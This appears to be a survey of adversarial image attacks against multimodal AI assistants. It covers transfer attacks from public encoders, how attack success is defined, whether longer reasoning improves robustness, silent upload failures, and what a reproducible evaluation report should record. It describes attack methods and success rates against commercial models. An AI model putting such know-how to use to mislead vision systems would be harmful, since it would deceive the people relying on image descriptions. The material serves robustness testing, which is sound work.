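Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They perturbed 100 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, so that three public encoders would give each one a vector further from that of the original. They then asked Bard, Google's assistant at the time, to describe each picture. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, and ignored mistakes about number, colour or background.

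Bard got the main object wrong in 22 of 100 images after the attack and in none before it. Perturbations computed against complete open multimodal models fooled it on only 10 images. Dong and colleagues suggest that commercial and open systems have similar vision encoders but very different language models.

They also tried the 100 images from the encoder attack on three other assistants. Some assistants refused to describe some of the images, and the last two columns below show how much the results depend on how refusals are treated.

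| Assistant | Wrong object | Refused | Wrong, as a share of pictures described | Wrong or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22 | 5 | 23% | 27% |
| Bing Chat | 26 | 30 | 37% | 56% |
| GPT-4V | 45 | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86 | 0 | 86% | 86% |

Bard does best and ERNIE Bot worst on every count. Bing Chat beats GPT-4V only if refusals don't count as failures. It refused because it detected noise in the pictures, which is a sensible response to tampering but still a failure for someone who needs a description.

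The same study shows that a weak attack can make a model look robust. On a subset of 20 photographs, perturbations computed on one encoder fooled Bard once, those computed on either of two other encoders never fooled it, and those computed on all three together fooled it four times. A tester who had only one of the two unsuccessful encoders would have found no sign of weakness.

### What counts as a successful attack

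Later studies report much higher success rates on newer models, but they often define success differently. Many of them run targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a second picture and tries to make the assistant describe that one instead. A judge scores how similar the assistant's description is to a description of the target, and the attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold $t$. If $s_i$ is the score for image $i$, the success rate over $n$ images is

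$$\mathrm{ASR}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]$$

Raising the threshold can only lower an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack's scores on five images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95. Its success rate is 60% at a threshold of 0.5 and 20% at 0.9, so readers could take the same attack for a serious threat or a minor one.

An untargeted attack only has to make the model's description of an image wrong, or different enough from the original. One such attack in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) succeeded 64.7% of the time on Claude 3.5, 47.2% on GPT-4o, 38.7% on GPT-5 and 37.0% on Gemini 2.0.

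*VisInject* (2026) applies both the targeted and the untargeted definition of success to the same replies from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model. The perturbations affected 100% of the replies but produced the attacker's chosen content in only 0.41%. The researchers also uploaded one perturbed image to GPT-4o, where the attack failed. They rightly note that a single failure does not show whether such attacks work on closed models.

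Success also depends on whether the attacker prepared for the particular photograph. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computes one perturbation per target and reuses it on many photographs. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on photographs used to compute the perturbation and 61.7% of the time on new ones. The lower figure applies to an attacker who doesn't know in advance which pictures people will upload.

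Newer models are still vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. Attack methods are also improving. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, used several CLIP encoders to compute targeted attacks that worked on commercial assistants. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, extended that method by varying the brightness and colour balance of the images during the computation, and found that the new version outperformed earlier attacks on both open and closed models.

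*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tries to reduce the judge's errors by showing it only the clean image and the replies, and by using a judge with a different architecture from the model under attack.

These success rates don't measure loss of VQA accuracy, because most of the tests ask only for a description of the image. The study of Claude 4.6 and 4.7 limits that description to one sentence of 20 words, which leaves room for little more than the main subject. An assistant that gets the subject wrong might still answer questions about the background correctly, as LLaVA did.

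### Does more reasoning time help?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether letting a model reason for longer before it answers protects it against adversarial inputs. Most of the study concerns text. For the image tests, they gave a version of OpenAI's o1 model a list of class labels and asked it to classify photographs from ImageNet-A and Attack-Bard, a collection of 200 photographs perturbed by Dong and colleagues' method. They also tested it on clean copies of the Attack-Bard photographs.

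More reasoning generally raised accuracy on all three sets. On the perturbed photographs, the error rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest reasoning level shown. The standard error of that 7-point difference is about 5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the evidence for an improvement is modest. Accuracy on clean photographs rose too, so the model may simply have become better at classification. The perturbations dated from 2023 and targeted other models, and Zaremba and colleagues leave stronger image attacks to future research.

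*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used the same photographs to test open models, some with hardened vision encoders. The table shows each model's accuracy when it answered directly and when it first described the image in detail. The LLaVA models chose among 30 labels and the two larger models among 1,000, so accuracy cannot be compared between the two groups.

| Model | Clean: direct → reasoning | Perturbed: direct → reasoning |
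|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE-2 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarially trained throughout | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

Reasoning helped the two hardened models about equally on clean and perturbed photographs. It helped the other three less on perturbed photographs, so the gap between their clean and perturbed accuracy grew. For LLaVA-1.5, the gap grew from 31.5 to 37.5 points, even though accuracy on perturbed photographs rose. Saxena and colleagues also found that accuracy rose while the gap widened when they tested ordinary corruptions.

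McDonald and colleagues conclude that only hardened models benefit significantly on perturbed photographs, but this depends on their strict significance level of 0.01. At the more common level of 0.05, the gains of the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 ($p = 0.042$) and Qwen2.5-VL ($p = 0.013$) would also be significant. Their tests of a reasoning version of InternVL3.5, run 30 times at each setting, support the conclusion better. Letting this model reason for thousands of tokens brought significant gains only after they had hardened its encoder with FARE.

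Another of their experiments suggests why. Longer reasoning can make better use of visual information, but it can't restore what the encoder has lost. They had the LLaVA models describe perturbed photographs, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the label from the descriptions alone. The ordinary LLaVA described a picture of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract representation of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. The most robust LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and with more reasoning Claude's answer changed from "redshank" to the correct "American coot".

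### Faults that look like robustness or fragility

An image can fail to upload without anyone noticing. Asadi and colleagues warn that models then "fail silently" and describe a picture they never received. Under instructions common in evaluations, most of the models they tested did this for 90–100% of questions.

Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 50% without, and noise does it no harm at all. If one in ten of the noisy images fails to upload, its measured accuracy will be

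$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 77\%$$

and the tester will report a 3-point drop that has nothing to do with vision. This could well happen, because noisy pictures compress badly and make larger files. A few control images, each containing a random code that the model has to read out, would show whether uploads are getting through.

Testers also need to repeat each request, because replies vary. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to diagnose a medical image that wasn't there, its answers ranged from "normal" to several serious diseases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V reports that the model sometimes read real medical images correctly and sometimes incorrectly when asked the same question.

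Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o instead of the newer GPT-5 because API problems made reliable evaluation difficult. Other studies leave failed requests out of the total, as Han and colleagues did when comparing GPT-4V and Gemini. If requests fail more often for altered images than for clean ones, leaving them out biases the measured drop in performance.

### What a reproducible report must record

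Others can check a test of a closed assistant only if its report includes the following:

- The exact model version, the dates of the tests and the route to the model, whether an app, the developer's API or another company's cloud. Dong and colleagues gave both their test dates and the date of Bard's latest update.
- The image files as sent, including their dimensions and compression.
- The full prompt, the reasoning and sampling settings, the required output format, and the number and order of images in each request.
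- Separate counts of wrong answers, refusals, vague replies and failed requests, with the rule for scoring each.
- Results for repeated clean images and for the same questions without images, collected over the same period as the main test.
- For attacks, the public models behind the perturbations, the budget, the number of attempts per image, and the definition of success, including the judge and any threshold.
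- Results for at least one model with public weights on the same images, which others can rerun after the commercial model has gone.
- Every reply in full. After the company retires the model, other researchers can still mark its saved replies with a stricter threshold or a better judge.
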